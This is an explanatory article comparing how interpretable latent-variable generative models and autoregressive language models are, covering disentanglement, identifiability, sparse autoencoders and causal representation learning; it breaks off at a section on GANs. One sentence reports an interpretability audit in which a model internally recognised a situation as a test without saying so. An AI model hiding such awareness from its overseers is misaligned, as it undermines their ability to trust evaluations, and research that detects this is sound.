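# Are latent-variable generative models easier to interpret than autoregressive ones?

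## Two ways to build a generative model, and what it means to interpret one

A generative model learns the probability distribution behind a collection of data, such as photographs or sentences, and can then produce new examples of the same kind. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, and most follow one of two broad designs. A latent-variable model draws hidden numbers at random and then turns them into an image or a text. These numbers are called latent variables because they are not observed in the data. Variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models all work this way. An autoregressive model generates data piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it, without latent variables of this kind. Most large language models do this with tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

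The latent-variable design appeals to anyone who wants to understand what happens inside such a network, because a declared latent variable looks like a control that can be adjusted on its own. If changing one variable while holding everything else fixed makes a generated face smile and alters nothing else in the picture, that variable presumably stands for smiling. An autoregressive transformer (the type of network behind almost every large language model) has no declared latent variables. It computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes an input, but its designers didn't assign a meaning to any of them.

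But the designers of latent-variable models rarely assign meanings to the latent variables either, and training usually determines what each one controls. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025) contrasts these models with factor analysis, an older statistical method that might explain a set of exam results by a few underlying abilities. In factor analysis, the main interest is in what the latent variables mean, and a statistician needs a strong theoretical reason to change them. In a variational autoencoder or a diffusion model, they serve mainly to produce realistic data, and engineers freely alter the architecture whenever that improves the results.

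### The two formulas

Let x be one item of data consisting of n pieces, x₁ to xₙ: a sentence of n tokens, for instance. An autoregressive model computes the probability of the whole item as a product:

p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p(x) is the probability that the model gives to x, the vertical bar means "given", and ∏ᵢ means "multiply together for every i from 1 to n". The probability of "the cat sat" is the probability of "the" at the start, times that of "cat" after "the", times that of "sat" after "the cat". The network computes these factors. Chen (2025) points out in *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* that the model has no unobserved random variables, so its probability for a given text can be computed exactly. Training is also simple, because the true earlier tokens are always available and each factor becomes an ordinary prediction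 task.

A latent-variable model reaches the same quantity by another route:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

The symbol z stands for the list of latent variables. The prior, p(z), gives the probability of each setting of z before any data come in, and is usually a plain bell curve for each variable. A network called the decoder supplies p(x | z), the probability of the data item given a value of z. The integral adds up p(x | z) over every possible z, weighting each by p(z). Generating a new item only requires drawing a z from the prior and decoding it. Training is harder, because nobody can compute the integral exactly when the decoder is a neural network. *VERaiPHY* (2026), which gives both formulas, describes two ways around this. Variational autoencoders maximise a computable lower bound on log p(x). Generative adversarial networks never compute p(x), and instead learn by training two networks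 against each other.

The product formula is an identity of probability theory, the chain rule, and holds for every distribution, including one that latent variables produced. In principle, then, both designs can describe the same data. They differ in what the network has to compute along the way. Fleuret (2025), in *The Free Transformer*, illustrates this with a coin. Toss it once and call the result Z, either 1 or 0. Then write a string of symbols, each of which copies Z except that it flips with a small probability ε. With Z declared, the rule is trivial: every symbol equals Z with probability 1 − ε, whatever the others are. Without Z, the model has to work out from the symbols so far which way the coin probably fell. After t symbols, s of them ones, the probability that the next symbol is a one is

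[(1−ε)^(s+1) · ε^(t−s) + ε^(s+1) · (1−ε)^(t−s)] / [(1−ε)^s · ε^(t−s) + ε^s · (1−ε)^(t−s)]

If ε is 0.1 and the string so far is 1, 1, 0, the coin shows 1 with probability 0.9, and the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.82.

Fleuret concludes that a purely autoregressive model needs extra capacity to infer later what a latent variable would have specified at the start. A few wrong tokens early on may also derail generation. And the model forms its key concepts only because fitting the training data requires them, which may be a weakness on unfamiliar inputs. These are drawbacks, but they do not show that the model lacks the concepts. In the coin example, the model's prediction equals ε + (1 − 2ε) times the probability that Z is 1, so anyone who knows ε can calculate the model's estimate of the coin from its output. A network that predicts these strings well has to track the coin, even if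 it has no explicit variable for it.

### Five families and their hybrids

A variational autoencoder has two networks: an encoder that maps a data item to a distribution over z, and a decoder that maps z back to the data. Since z usually holds far fewer numbers than the data item, the information passes through a bottleneck, a layer of restricted capacity or form. A generative adversarial network also starts from a short list of random numbers z, which a generator turns into an image. A second network, the discriminator, classifies images as real or generated, and training pushes the generator to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. The standard version has no encoder, so there is no direct way to find the z for an existing photograph.

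A diffusion model takes an image and destroys it in steps. After t steps the image has become

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · noise

where x₀ is the clean image and aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. The noisy versions x₁, x₂ and so on are the latent variables. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents the design as a variational autoencoder whose encoder is a fixed noising process; only the way back, from noise to image, has to be learnt, and the network usually learns it by predicting the noise. The noise falls on every number in the image, so each latent variable is exactly as large as the data. A colour image, in the representation that Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, uses, is a block of height × width × 3 numbers. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels that makes 786,432, and every one of its noisy versions contains 786,432 numbers as well. This is nothing like a short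 panel of handles.

Joint-embedding predictors are often discussed alongside generative models, although they generate no data. An embedding is a list of numbers that an encoder computes to represent its input. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced I-JEPA, which typically selects four target blocks of a picture, each covering 15 to 20 per cent of it, and predicts their embeddings from a large block of the rest. The training loss is the squared distance between the predicted embeddings and the ones that a second encoder computes. Gögl and Yau (2026), in *Var-JEPA*, call the separation from generative models "largely rhetorical rather than structural". They show that replacing the encoders and the predictor with probability distributions and adding decoders produces a pair of coupled variational autoencoders. But a standard joint-embedding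 predictor has no decoder, which makes it harder to interpret because one cannot change a variable and see the effect in a picture.

| Family | Declared latent variable | Smaller than the data? | Encoder? | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | A vector z | Usually | Yes, learned | The data, from z |
| Generative adversarial network | Random noise z | Usually | No | The generator outputs data from z; the discriminator predicts whether data are real |
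| Diffusion model | A series of noisy copies of the data | No, the same size | A fixed noising process takes its place | The noise in a noisy copy, or equivalently the clean data |
| Joint-embedding predictor (not generative) | Embeddings, with an optional extra variable z | Not necessarily | Yes, usually two | The embedding of a hidden part |
| Autoregressive model | None | Does not apply | No | The next piece of data |

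Hybrids are common, so a system's family name is a poor guide to what it contains. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) mentions compressing data with a variational autoencoder before a diffusion model generates them, which brings the bottleneck back. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that autoregressive image generators first turn the picture into discrete tokens. Recent ones predict the whole picture at the next finer scale instead of the next token. Hong and Belkadi (2025), in *Multi-scale Autoregressive Models are Laplacian, Discrete, and Latent Diffusion Models in Disguise*, describe these generators as a fixed process that builds a pyramid of latent images and a learned process that runs back from coarse to fine.

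Some text models also combine the two approaches. In *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use explicit latent vectors to guide a transformer that otherwise generates text token by token. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) replaces the deterministic predictor in I-JEPA, a joint-embedding model, with one that contains a random latent variable.

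### Reading, changing and matching

People call a model "interpretable" when they can read a quantity from it, when they can change an internal variable and get the expected change in the output, or when its variables match something in the world. A model can have one of these properties and lack the others.

Researchers usually read a network's activations with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to recover a quantity from them. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* reports a test in which I-JEPA's weights were frozen and a linear classifier was trained on top, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For one size of network, the classifier labelled 79.3 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 77.2 per cent for a masked autoencoder of the same size, which learns by filling in missing pixels. Such scores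 show that a simple rule can extract the information from the activations, but not whether the network uses it or whether any single activation stands for "dog".

Activations can be interpreted without labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. However, the training objective rewards only reconstruction and doesn't explicitly encourage descriptions that are readable or true to the model, so the researchers checked their case studies with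 independent methods.

In an intervention, researchers change an internal variable and observe what happens to the output. With a generative adversarial network, they alter one number in z and generate the image again. With a transformer, they overwrite some activations partway through the computation and let the remaining layers run. Both designs therefore allow interventions, which were what made declared variables look attractive. Researchers don't have to search for a declared variable, since its designer already knows where it is, but changing it may not have a clean effect. Altering one number in z may change a face's smile, lighting and apparent age together, or produce something that no longer looks like a face. A successful intervention is better evidence than a probe that a variable is faithful, meaning that it corresponds to what the model computes with.

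Matching is the most demanding of these properties because it concerns the world outside the model. The true factors are the quantities that produced the data, such as the position and colour of a ball in a photograph. Disentanglement means that each internal variable changes with only one true factor. Identifiability is a guarantee that training recovers the true factors up to a stated ambiguity. It is called linear identifiability if that ambiguity is a linear map.

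Many different sets of variables often satisfy a training objective equally well. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows that once a joint-embedding predictor reaches zero error, multiplying all its embeddings by any invertible matrix and adjusting the predictor to match keeps the error at zero. Suppose one trained network has a variable for a ball's position and another for its colour. A second network could do just as well on the training objective with the variables u = position + colour and v = position − colour. A linear probe recovers the position from the second network perfectly, as (u + v)/2. But raising u alone changes both position and colour, and moving the ball without changing its colour requires raising u and v by the same amount. The second network is therefore readable, and controllable by anyone who knows the right direction, but not disentangled.

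To get a unique answer, theorists have to add assumptions or data. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) names restricting the family of models and adding auxiliary observations as two classical ways to do this. A well-known impossibility theorem rules out disentanglement from unlabelled data without some help of this kind. Work on representations can easily overlook the issue. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) credits an earlier study with capturing the geometry of language models' representations, but objects that it did not address the identification of latent variables. Direct tests of whether learned variables match the true factors mostly need artificial data, because nobody has a list of those factors for ordinary photographs or prose.

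### Finding variables that nobody declared

Researchers who study autoregressive models have developed tools for finding candidate variables after training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of features from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction in activation space, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. The dictionary usually has many more entries than h has numbers, but training keeps almost all the strengths at zero for any one input. Researchers then collect the inputs on which a feature is strong and give it a name, such as "French text". They are still developing the tool. Der, Kamath and Thompson call it valuable and present a new variant in the June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The features can be unfaithful even when they reconstruct h well,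 since many dictionaries might rebuild the same activations.

Steering adds a direction v to a model's activations h, replacing h with h + αv, to push the output towards or away from a concept. The number α sets the strength. The direction may come from a sparse autoencoder, or from the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept. Adding a feature that is easy to name may still have little effect. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

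A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour, such as completing a repeated phrase. To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable parts of it and check whether the behaviour disappears, or disable everything else and check whether the behaviour remains. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team for years aimed mainly to break whole models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts interact.

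Researchers have begun to use the same vocabulary for both designs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey, in the October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), describe an improved method for reading concepts from a transformer's middle layers, and report that it more reliably reveals the "intermediate latent variables" in the model's reasoning. But the designs still differ. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* distinguishes tools that extract or steer representations after training from a generative factorization, which supports sampling as well as intervention. A declared latent variable has a prior p(z), and the decoder has learned to handle values drawn from it. A feature from a sparse autoencoder has no such prior, so researchers have to find by trial how far they can change it before the text becomes incoherent.

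### Order and bottleneck are separate choices

An autoregressive language model differs from a variational autoencoder in at least two ways. It predicts in a fixed order, and it has no bottleneck, meaning a small set of variables that the information about a whole text must pass through. Designers can choose these features independently. For example, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels also has no bottleneck, but it refines the whole image at every step rather than generating it piece by piece. Fleuret's Free Transformer keeps the left-to-right order and adds a latent variable Z of limited capacity at the middle layer. During generation, Z is sampled at random. During training, an encoder processes the whole sequence and produces a Z that helps the rest of the network reproduce it, while the loss penalises any information in Z above a threshold per token. Without this penalty,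 the encoder could copy the entire text into Z, and the decoder would be useless on its own.

Fleuret varied that threshold on artificial strings. Each string started as 64 underscores, eight of which were replaced by a run of one letter at a random position. Every character then had a 1 in 16 chance of becoming an exclamation mark. Fleuret gave the model the letter in a prompt and generated groups of strings, each group from a single Z, to see what Z encoded. With a threshold of 1/64 of a bit per token, the model behaved like an ordinary transformer. At 1/8 of a bit, Z encoded only the position of the letters. At a higher threshold, Z also encoded the exclamation marks, and at the highest setting it encoded the full string and generation went wrong.

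This is consistent with a simple calculation. A block of eight letters can start at 57 places in a row of 64, so specifying which one takes about 5.8 bits. Over 64 tokens, a threshold of 1/64 of a bit per token lets roughly one bit through without penalty, and a threshold of 1/8 lets through roughly eight. The order of prediction stayed the same throughout, and the capacity of the bottleneck determined whether the latent variable matched a true factor of the strings. However, these strings were constructed to have one dominant hidden quantity, which natural text does not have.

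If a variational autoencoder is easier to interpret than a language model, the cause may be the autoencoder's bottleneck, the language model's order of prediction, or the fact that one produces images and the other text. Some researchers think left-to-right prediction itself makes a model harder to interpret. A fair test of that claim would compare networks that differ in their order of prediction and in as little else as possible.

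## Variational autoencoders and when their codes match the true factors

Most research on disentanglement has used variational autoencoders, whose training objective limits how much information the latent variables can carry. If an explicit bottleneck were enough to make a model's variables match the true factors, it should do so in these networks.

### The training objective, term by term

Suppose the data are pictures of a white shape on a black background. For each latent variable zᵢ, the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ. The model then draws

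zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ

where εᵢ is random noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sampled values together form the picture's code. The decoder receives only the code and assigns a probability to every possible picture. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the data:

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for the picture x, which researchers call the posterior. The first term rewards reconstruction: it is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the original picture, over codes drawn from the posterior. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior lies from the prior p(z). It is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. If the prior is a standard bell curve, each latent variable contributes

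½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

A variable with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture has no KL penalty, but its value is pure noise. To carry information, its mean has to vary between pictures or its noise has to shrink, and either change increases the penalty. If σ is 0.1 and μ² averages 0.99, the average penalty is 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which is enough information to distinguish roughly ten values.

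The whole expression is a lower bound on log p(x). The gap equals the divergence between the encoder's posterior and p(z | x), the true distribution of codes given the picture under the current decoder. This gap helps explain why some autoencoders learn disentangled codes and others learn codes that carry no information about the picture.

### What a larger beta does

The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies the second term by a number β, usually greater than 1. With β = 4, an extra nat of information in the code improves the objective only if it raises the log-probability of the reconstruction by more than 4 nats. A larger β therefore restricts the information in the code more tightly without removing any latent variables.

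*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each latent variable as a noisy channel and the divergence term as a limit on its capacity. When the limit is tight, the posteriors of different pictures overlap, so the decoder sometimes reconstructs the wrong picture. These mistakes add least to the reconstruction error when pictures with neighbouring codes look alike. Training therefore favours codes in which a small step along a latent variable makes a small change in the picture.

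Burgess and colleagues first used pictures of a single blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. A standard variational autoencoder spread these two factors over four latent variables, and small changes to the code sometimes made the blob jump or appear twice. With β = 150, the network used two variables and the blob moved smoothly. Their second test used dSprites, a collection of simple shapes that vary in position, size, outline and rotation, and raised the permitted capacity from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, the code carried only position. Size was added at around 6 nats, and outline and rotation appeared in the reconstructions later. Because this second network received the true factors as its input, the test shows which factors are worth encoding first, but not that a network would discover them from pixels.

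A tight bottleneck also discards detail, so reconstructions become blurry.

### Posterior collapse

The divergence term can also leave the code with no information about the picture. In posterior collapse, the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture, and the decoder does not use z. A weak decoder would then do badly, because it could only produce the same blurred average each time, but an autoregressive decoder can still do well, just as the model in Fleuret's coin example could infer the toss from earlier symbols.

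The lower bound can favour a decoder that ignores the code z. If the decoder ignores z, the true distribution of codes given any picture is the prior. The encoder can match the prior exactly, so the bound equals log p(x). If the decoder uses z, the encoder's bell curves usually only approximate the true distribution, and the bound falls below log p(x). Using the code therefore raises the bound only if it increases log p(x) by more than this gap.

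Collapse can affect only some variables, and a large β makes it more likely. A β below 1 counteracts it but also weakens the pressure towards disentanglement. Fleuret's threshold on the information in the code also counteracts collapse. The problem matters particularly for text models with latent codes, whose decoders are usually autoregressive.

### Why the data cannot settle the question

An informative code may still not separate the true factors. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved the impossibility theorem mentioned in the previous section. If z consists of two or more independent latent variables and has a probability density, then infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) exactly the same distribution as z, even though every component of f(z) depends on every component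 of z almost everywhere (Theorem 1).

The two-dimensional Gaussian case needs only a rotation. Let z₁ be a shape's position and z₂ its brightness, each following a standard bell curve independently of the other. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The factors (1, 0) become (0.71, 0.71), so moving the shape without changing its brightness changes both new variables. But u₁ and u₂ each have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so (u₁, u₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂).

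A second model can draw u from this distribution, rotate it back by 45 degrees and then produce the picture exactly as the first model does. Each picture has the same probability under both models. An encoder that is disentangled with respect to one model is entangled with respect to the other, and nobody can tell from the pictures which model is the true one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even unlimited data would not help. A prior of a different shape would not help either. For example, a 45-degree rotation would change a uniform distribution over a square, but the theorem supplies other functions that leave it unchanged.

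The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, but real data may have structure that narrows the possibilities. Locatello and colleagues therefore conclude that disentanglement needs inductive biases, or built-in tendencies to arrive at some solutions rather than others. The model must have a suitable bias, and the data must fit it.

### The bias in a diagonal posterior

The variational autoencoder has a bias of this kind because engineers usually give its encoder a diagonal covariance matrix for computational convenience. The encoder outputs one σ for each latent variable and no correlations between them. Rotating the latent variables leaves p(x) unchanged, but it can lower the bound that training maximises.

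For example, suppose a linear decoder has pixel noise of variance 1, and that raising z₁ by one unit changes the picture by 3 units, while raising z₂ by one unit changes it by 1 unit in a perpendicular direction. The true distribution of codes given a picture then has an inverse covariance matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 2). For the rotated variables u, the rows are (6, 4) and (4, 6). A diagonal posterior can match the first matrix exactly but cannot represent the 4s in the second, so with u even the best diagonal posterior leaves the bound ½ ln(36/20) ≈ 0.29 nats lower for every picture. Training with the ordinary objective therefore favours z over u, although both fit the data equally well.

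For decoders that are not linear, Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, uses an exact identity for the best Gaussian posterior, whose covariance matrix is Σ:

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βs²) · E[JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH]

I is the identity matrix, s² is the variance of the pixel noise, d(z) is the decoder's output and H contains its second derivatives. Column i of J describes how the picture changes when zᵢ moves. Each off-diagonal entry of JᵀJ is the dot product of two columns, so it is zero when the two latent variables change the picture in perpendicular directions. Forcing Σ to be diagonal therefore pushes the decoder towards variables with perpendicular effects. A larger β widens the posteriors, so this pressure applies over more of the latent space.

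Allen also explains why the result is unreliable. The identity constrains the sum of two terms, so one can offset the other. It constrains only their average over the codes that the encoder produces for a picture. Allen's definition of disentanglement also requires that the strength of each variable's effect not depend on the others, which follows only approximately.

In the linear example, the code could also fail to match the true factors in two other ways. If both variables changed the picture by 3 units, the inverse covariance matrix would be the same after any rotation, so a diagonal posterior would not single out any rotation. If the true factors were u₁ and u₂, the autoencoder would still learn z₁ and z₂, because it is biased towards variables with perpendicular effects on the picture. Allen avoids the second problem by defining the target as the independent components of the data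 distribution, whichever variables originally produced the data. That target is coherent, but a particular physical quantity can be read from the code only if it coincides with one of those components.

Experiments support the idea that a diagonal posterior helps disentanglement. On dSprites, Allen found that disentanglement broadly increased with β when posteriors were diagonal, but showed no clear trend when they could include correlations. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, replaced the diagonal posterior of a β-VAE with a more flexible one and kept the rest of the network and training procedure the same. They measured disentanglement with DCI, a score that reaches 1 when each latent variable helps to predict only one true factor. With the more flexible posterior, the score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites, and from 0.53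 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a set of images of rendered rooms that each contain one object.

These are averages over ten training runs. For the ordinary β-VAE on 3DShapes, the standard deviation across runs was 0.30, so the outcome varied greatly between random starts even with the helpful bias.

### Twelve thousand models

To measure this variation, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 variational autoencoders. They used six methods on seven datasets, with six regularisation strengths for each method and 50 random seeds for each setting. (A seed fixes a training run's random numbers, including the network's starting weights.) One method was the β-VAE, another gradually relaxed the bottleneck, and the other four penalised statistical dependence between latent variables in different ways. All the networks had ten latent variables and the same architecture. The datasets were dSprites, three versions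 of it with added colour, noise or background, and one collection each of pictures of cars, toys and simple rooms.

The researchers knew the true factors of every picture and scored the networks with six disentanglement metrics. One, the mutual information gap, takes the two latent variables that carry the most information about a given factor and measures how much more the first carries than the second. Five of the six metrics correlated with one another, though the strength of the correlation depended on the dataset.

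No method was consistently best. The choice of method explained on average 37 per cent of the variance in scores, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed, and a run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

Training fifty networks and keeping the best would help, but the metrics require the true factors, which are unknown in practice. Locatello and colleagues checked whether quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the training objective, could be used instead, and found no dependable relation between them and disentanglement. They also tested whether settings chosen on one dataset worked on another. These settings did at least as well as a random choice in 59.3 per cent of trials when the metric stayed the same, and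 in 54.9 per cent when the metric changed too. When only the seed changed, the figure was 80.7 per cent, so labels help to find good settings, but a run with those settings can still turn out badly.

One reason for the weak link between method and result may be that the penalties generally reduced correlations between the sampled latent variables, while researchers usually take the encoder's means as the representation. Those means generally became more dependent on each other as regularisation increased. The study also did not find that better-disentangled codes reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples.

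The study tested one architecture on small, artificial images, with a range of settings fixed in advance, so other choices might have given some methods better scores. Still, someone who trains one of these autoencoders on unlabelled data has no good way of knowing whether its variables match any of the true factors.

### What restores identifiability

In the rotation example, knowing which camera took each picture would help distinguish z from u. Suppose there are two cameras, and the standard deviation of the shape's position is twice as large in the second camera's pictures. In those pictures, z₁ and z₂ are still independent, but the rotated variables u₁ and u₂ have a correlation of 0.6. Requiring the latent variables to be independent within each camera's pictures can therefore rule out u.

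This is the idea behind iVAE, a variational autoencoder whose prior depends on an additional observed variable, such as the camera, the time or a class label. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, credit it with the first principled identifiability theory for models of this type. The guarantee assumes that the latent variables are independent once the additional variable is known. The additional variable must also change their distributions in enough different ways, so knowing which of two cameras was used would not help if both recorded identically distributed scenes.

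Paired observations can also help distinguish z from u. If two pictures differ only in the shape's position, one coordinate of z changes, but both coordinates of u do. We can therefore select z by choosing the code in which the fewest variables change within a pair. This requires pairs in which most factors stay the same, which neighbouring frames of a video might provide.

Labelling some of the pictures is a more direct way to match codes to factors, since training can then tie a chosen latent variable to a named factor. Shen and colleagues report competitive results with as few as about 100 labelled samples. But people must already know which factors matter and be able to recognise them, which limits the use of labels for discovering what a network has learned by itself.

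Interventions on the system that produces the data can work much like the second camera. A robot operator might change how one joint moves and film the arm before and after. According to Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, the standard guarantees for recovering each factor separately from such data make demanding assumptions:

- Each intervention alters exactly one factor and cuts its dependence on its causes.
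- Interventions come in pairs that act on the same factor in sufficiently different ways.
- The samples are independent, and the number of factors is known.

Acartürk and colleagues prove a weaker result under milder conditions. The interventions may affect several factors at once, as long as they also affect every cause of those factors and are varied enough as a set. Training then separates the affected group from everything else, but factors within the group may remain mixed.

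Stronger assumptions about the world can also take the place of extra data. Simon and colleagues assume that different factors always change the picture in perpendicular directions and that every combination of factor values can occur. With a further technical condition on how factors interact, they prove that the factors are identifiable from unlabelled data, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. They tested this on 720 networks with artificial data that satisfied the assumptions. Networks trained with a penalty for non-perpendicular effects often came close to full recovery, whereas unconstrained networks fitted the data equally well but failed to recover the factors. The result is better read as an example of the kind of assumption that Theorem 1, the impossibility result, shows to be necessary, since the theorem concerns arbitrary models and Simon and colleagues' proof works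 by excluding most of them. They present it instead as a challenge to the theorem.

### When one factor causes another

Most of these methods assume that the true factors are independent, but often they are not. *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses pictures of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. The light's position and the pendulum's angle determine the shadow's position and length. If a model had one latent variable for each of these four quantities, those variables would be correlated, and a prior in which they are independent could not reproduce the data. To fit the pictures, the model has to use some other set of variables.

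Shen and colleagues prove that methods with an independent prior fail to disentangle causally related factors even when training includes labels. Their own method learns a causal model as the prior, and needs some labels plus advance knowledge of at least the causal order. CausalVAE instead learns the causal graph, but uses labels for all the concepts. It computes its latent variables as

z = Aᵀz + ε

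where ε is independent noise and the matrix A records how strongly each concept affects the others. Changing the variable for the light then also changes those for the shadow, while changing the shadow leaves the light alone.

A good latent variable may change more than one thing in the picture. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) tests interventions on the same pendulum. When its model varies the light source, the shadow follows and the pendulum stays still. When the model moves only the shadow, it produces pictures that could not occur in reality. Both responses are correct for a causal model, but a test that requires each latent variable to change only one thing would count the first as a failure.

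Simon and colleagues' assumptions allow for dependent factors, but they don't cover the pendulum either. They require every combination of factor values to be possible, but a given light and pendulum angle allow only one shadow.

### Results on realistic data

Tests of new methods still rely heavily on artificial images. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) measures disentanglement on rendered cars, simple rooms and a toy robot scene, with a set of celebrity faces as its real-world test. *The 1st International Workshop on Disentangled Representation Learning for Controllable Generation (DRL4Real)* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2025 workshop held to move the field beyond synthetic benchmarks. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) distinguishes methods that have guarantees but work only on simple datasets from methods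 that perform well without guarantees. Its own method is in the second group and assumes that people know the target factors in advance.

*Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) reports good disentanglement after transferring a weakly supervised model to real microscope images that had no factor labels. But when the true factors are unknown or only partly known, this kind of result cannot show that the model recovered all of them.

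Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, avoided that problem by building their own data source. Their apparatus is a closed tunnel with a coloured lamp, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. Apart from noise, each image is determined by five settings: three colour intensities and two filter angles. A network trained with these settings as labels can recover all five from the images. The researchers then tried three methods that learn without the labels, one from the family that uses interventions, one from the family that uses multiple views and one from the family that uses sequences over time.

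None of the three methods consistently recovered the factors. With 60,000 images, the intervention method scored 0.285 on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true factor with a different learned variable and averages the strength of the correlations. A perfect score is 1. The method scored 0.891 on simulated images of the same tunnel without noise, which suggests that ordinary camera and lamp noise caused it to fail on the real ones. The multiple-view method found the lamp's colours but not the filter angles. The time-based method failed on the simulated images too, so noise cannot fully explain its failure. Gamella and colleagues could not determine whether its assumptions or its training procedure were responsible.

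Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, tested more methods on realistic simulated scenes. They reported the MCC along with R², the share of variation in the true factors that a regression can predict from the learned variables. The averages over three kinds of still image were:

| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, trained on the true factors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change (uses differences between domains) | 0.58 | 0.91 |
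| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity (assumes few dependencies) | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the four methods without factor labels thus produced codes that were readable but not disentangled. The comparison put these methods at a disadvantage because the data violated several of their assumptions, and the contrastive and multiple-view methods are designed to recover only groups of factors. The MCC of Sufficient Change rose clearly when the researchers supplied enough different domains. Its R² fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average, when they gave it incorrect domain labels on another set of images. On video, all five methods tested had an MCC between 0.17 and 0.25, with iVAE at about 0.19.

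Acartürk and colleagues reported more favourable results from robot-arm experiments in October 2026. In simulated pictures that met all the standard assumptions, their method estimated six joint angles without using angle labels in training. It was about as accurate as a supervised system trained on labels for 5 per cent of the dataset, or about 6,500 poses. The typical error was about 7 degrees for the best joint and 27 degrees for the worst. With all the labels, the supervised system reduced the worst joint's error to about 5 degrees. Only the joint angles varied between pictures, while the camera, lighting and background stayed the same.

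The next experiment used continuous video. Here the interventions also moved other joints, and the network had more latent variables than there were joints. With an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input, a regression on all 32 latent variables predicted 77 per cent of the variation in the joint angles, but one on the six variables set aside for the joints predicted only 23 per cent. Adding a penalty based on the interventions raised the figure for the six variables to 61 per cent and lowered the figure for all 32 to 67 per cent. The penalty moved most of the available information into the six intended variables, but the method does not guarantee that any one of them corresponds to a single joint.

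## Where readable variables appear in generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also starts from a list of latent variables, but its training objective gives none of them a reason to carry a meaning of its own. In the original version of the method, the discriminator D outputs the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts D to raise the following quantity and the generator G to lower it:

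E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real image and z is the random input, often 512 numbers. The latent variables enter this formula only through the pictures they produce. Rotating z leaves its bell-curve distribution unchanged, and the generator's first layer, which multiplies z by a matrix, can undo the rotation, so every picture comes out as before. In a variational autoencoder, the diagonal posterior favours some rotations over others. A plain GAN has no encoder and therefore no posterior, and its objective treats all rotations alike.

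### Dissecting a generator

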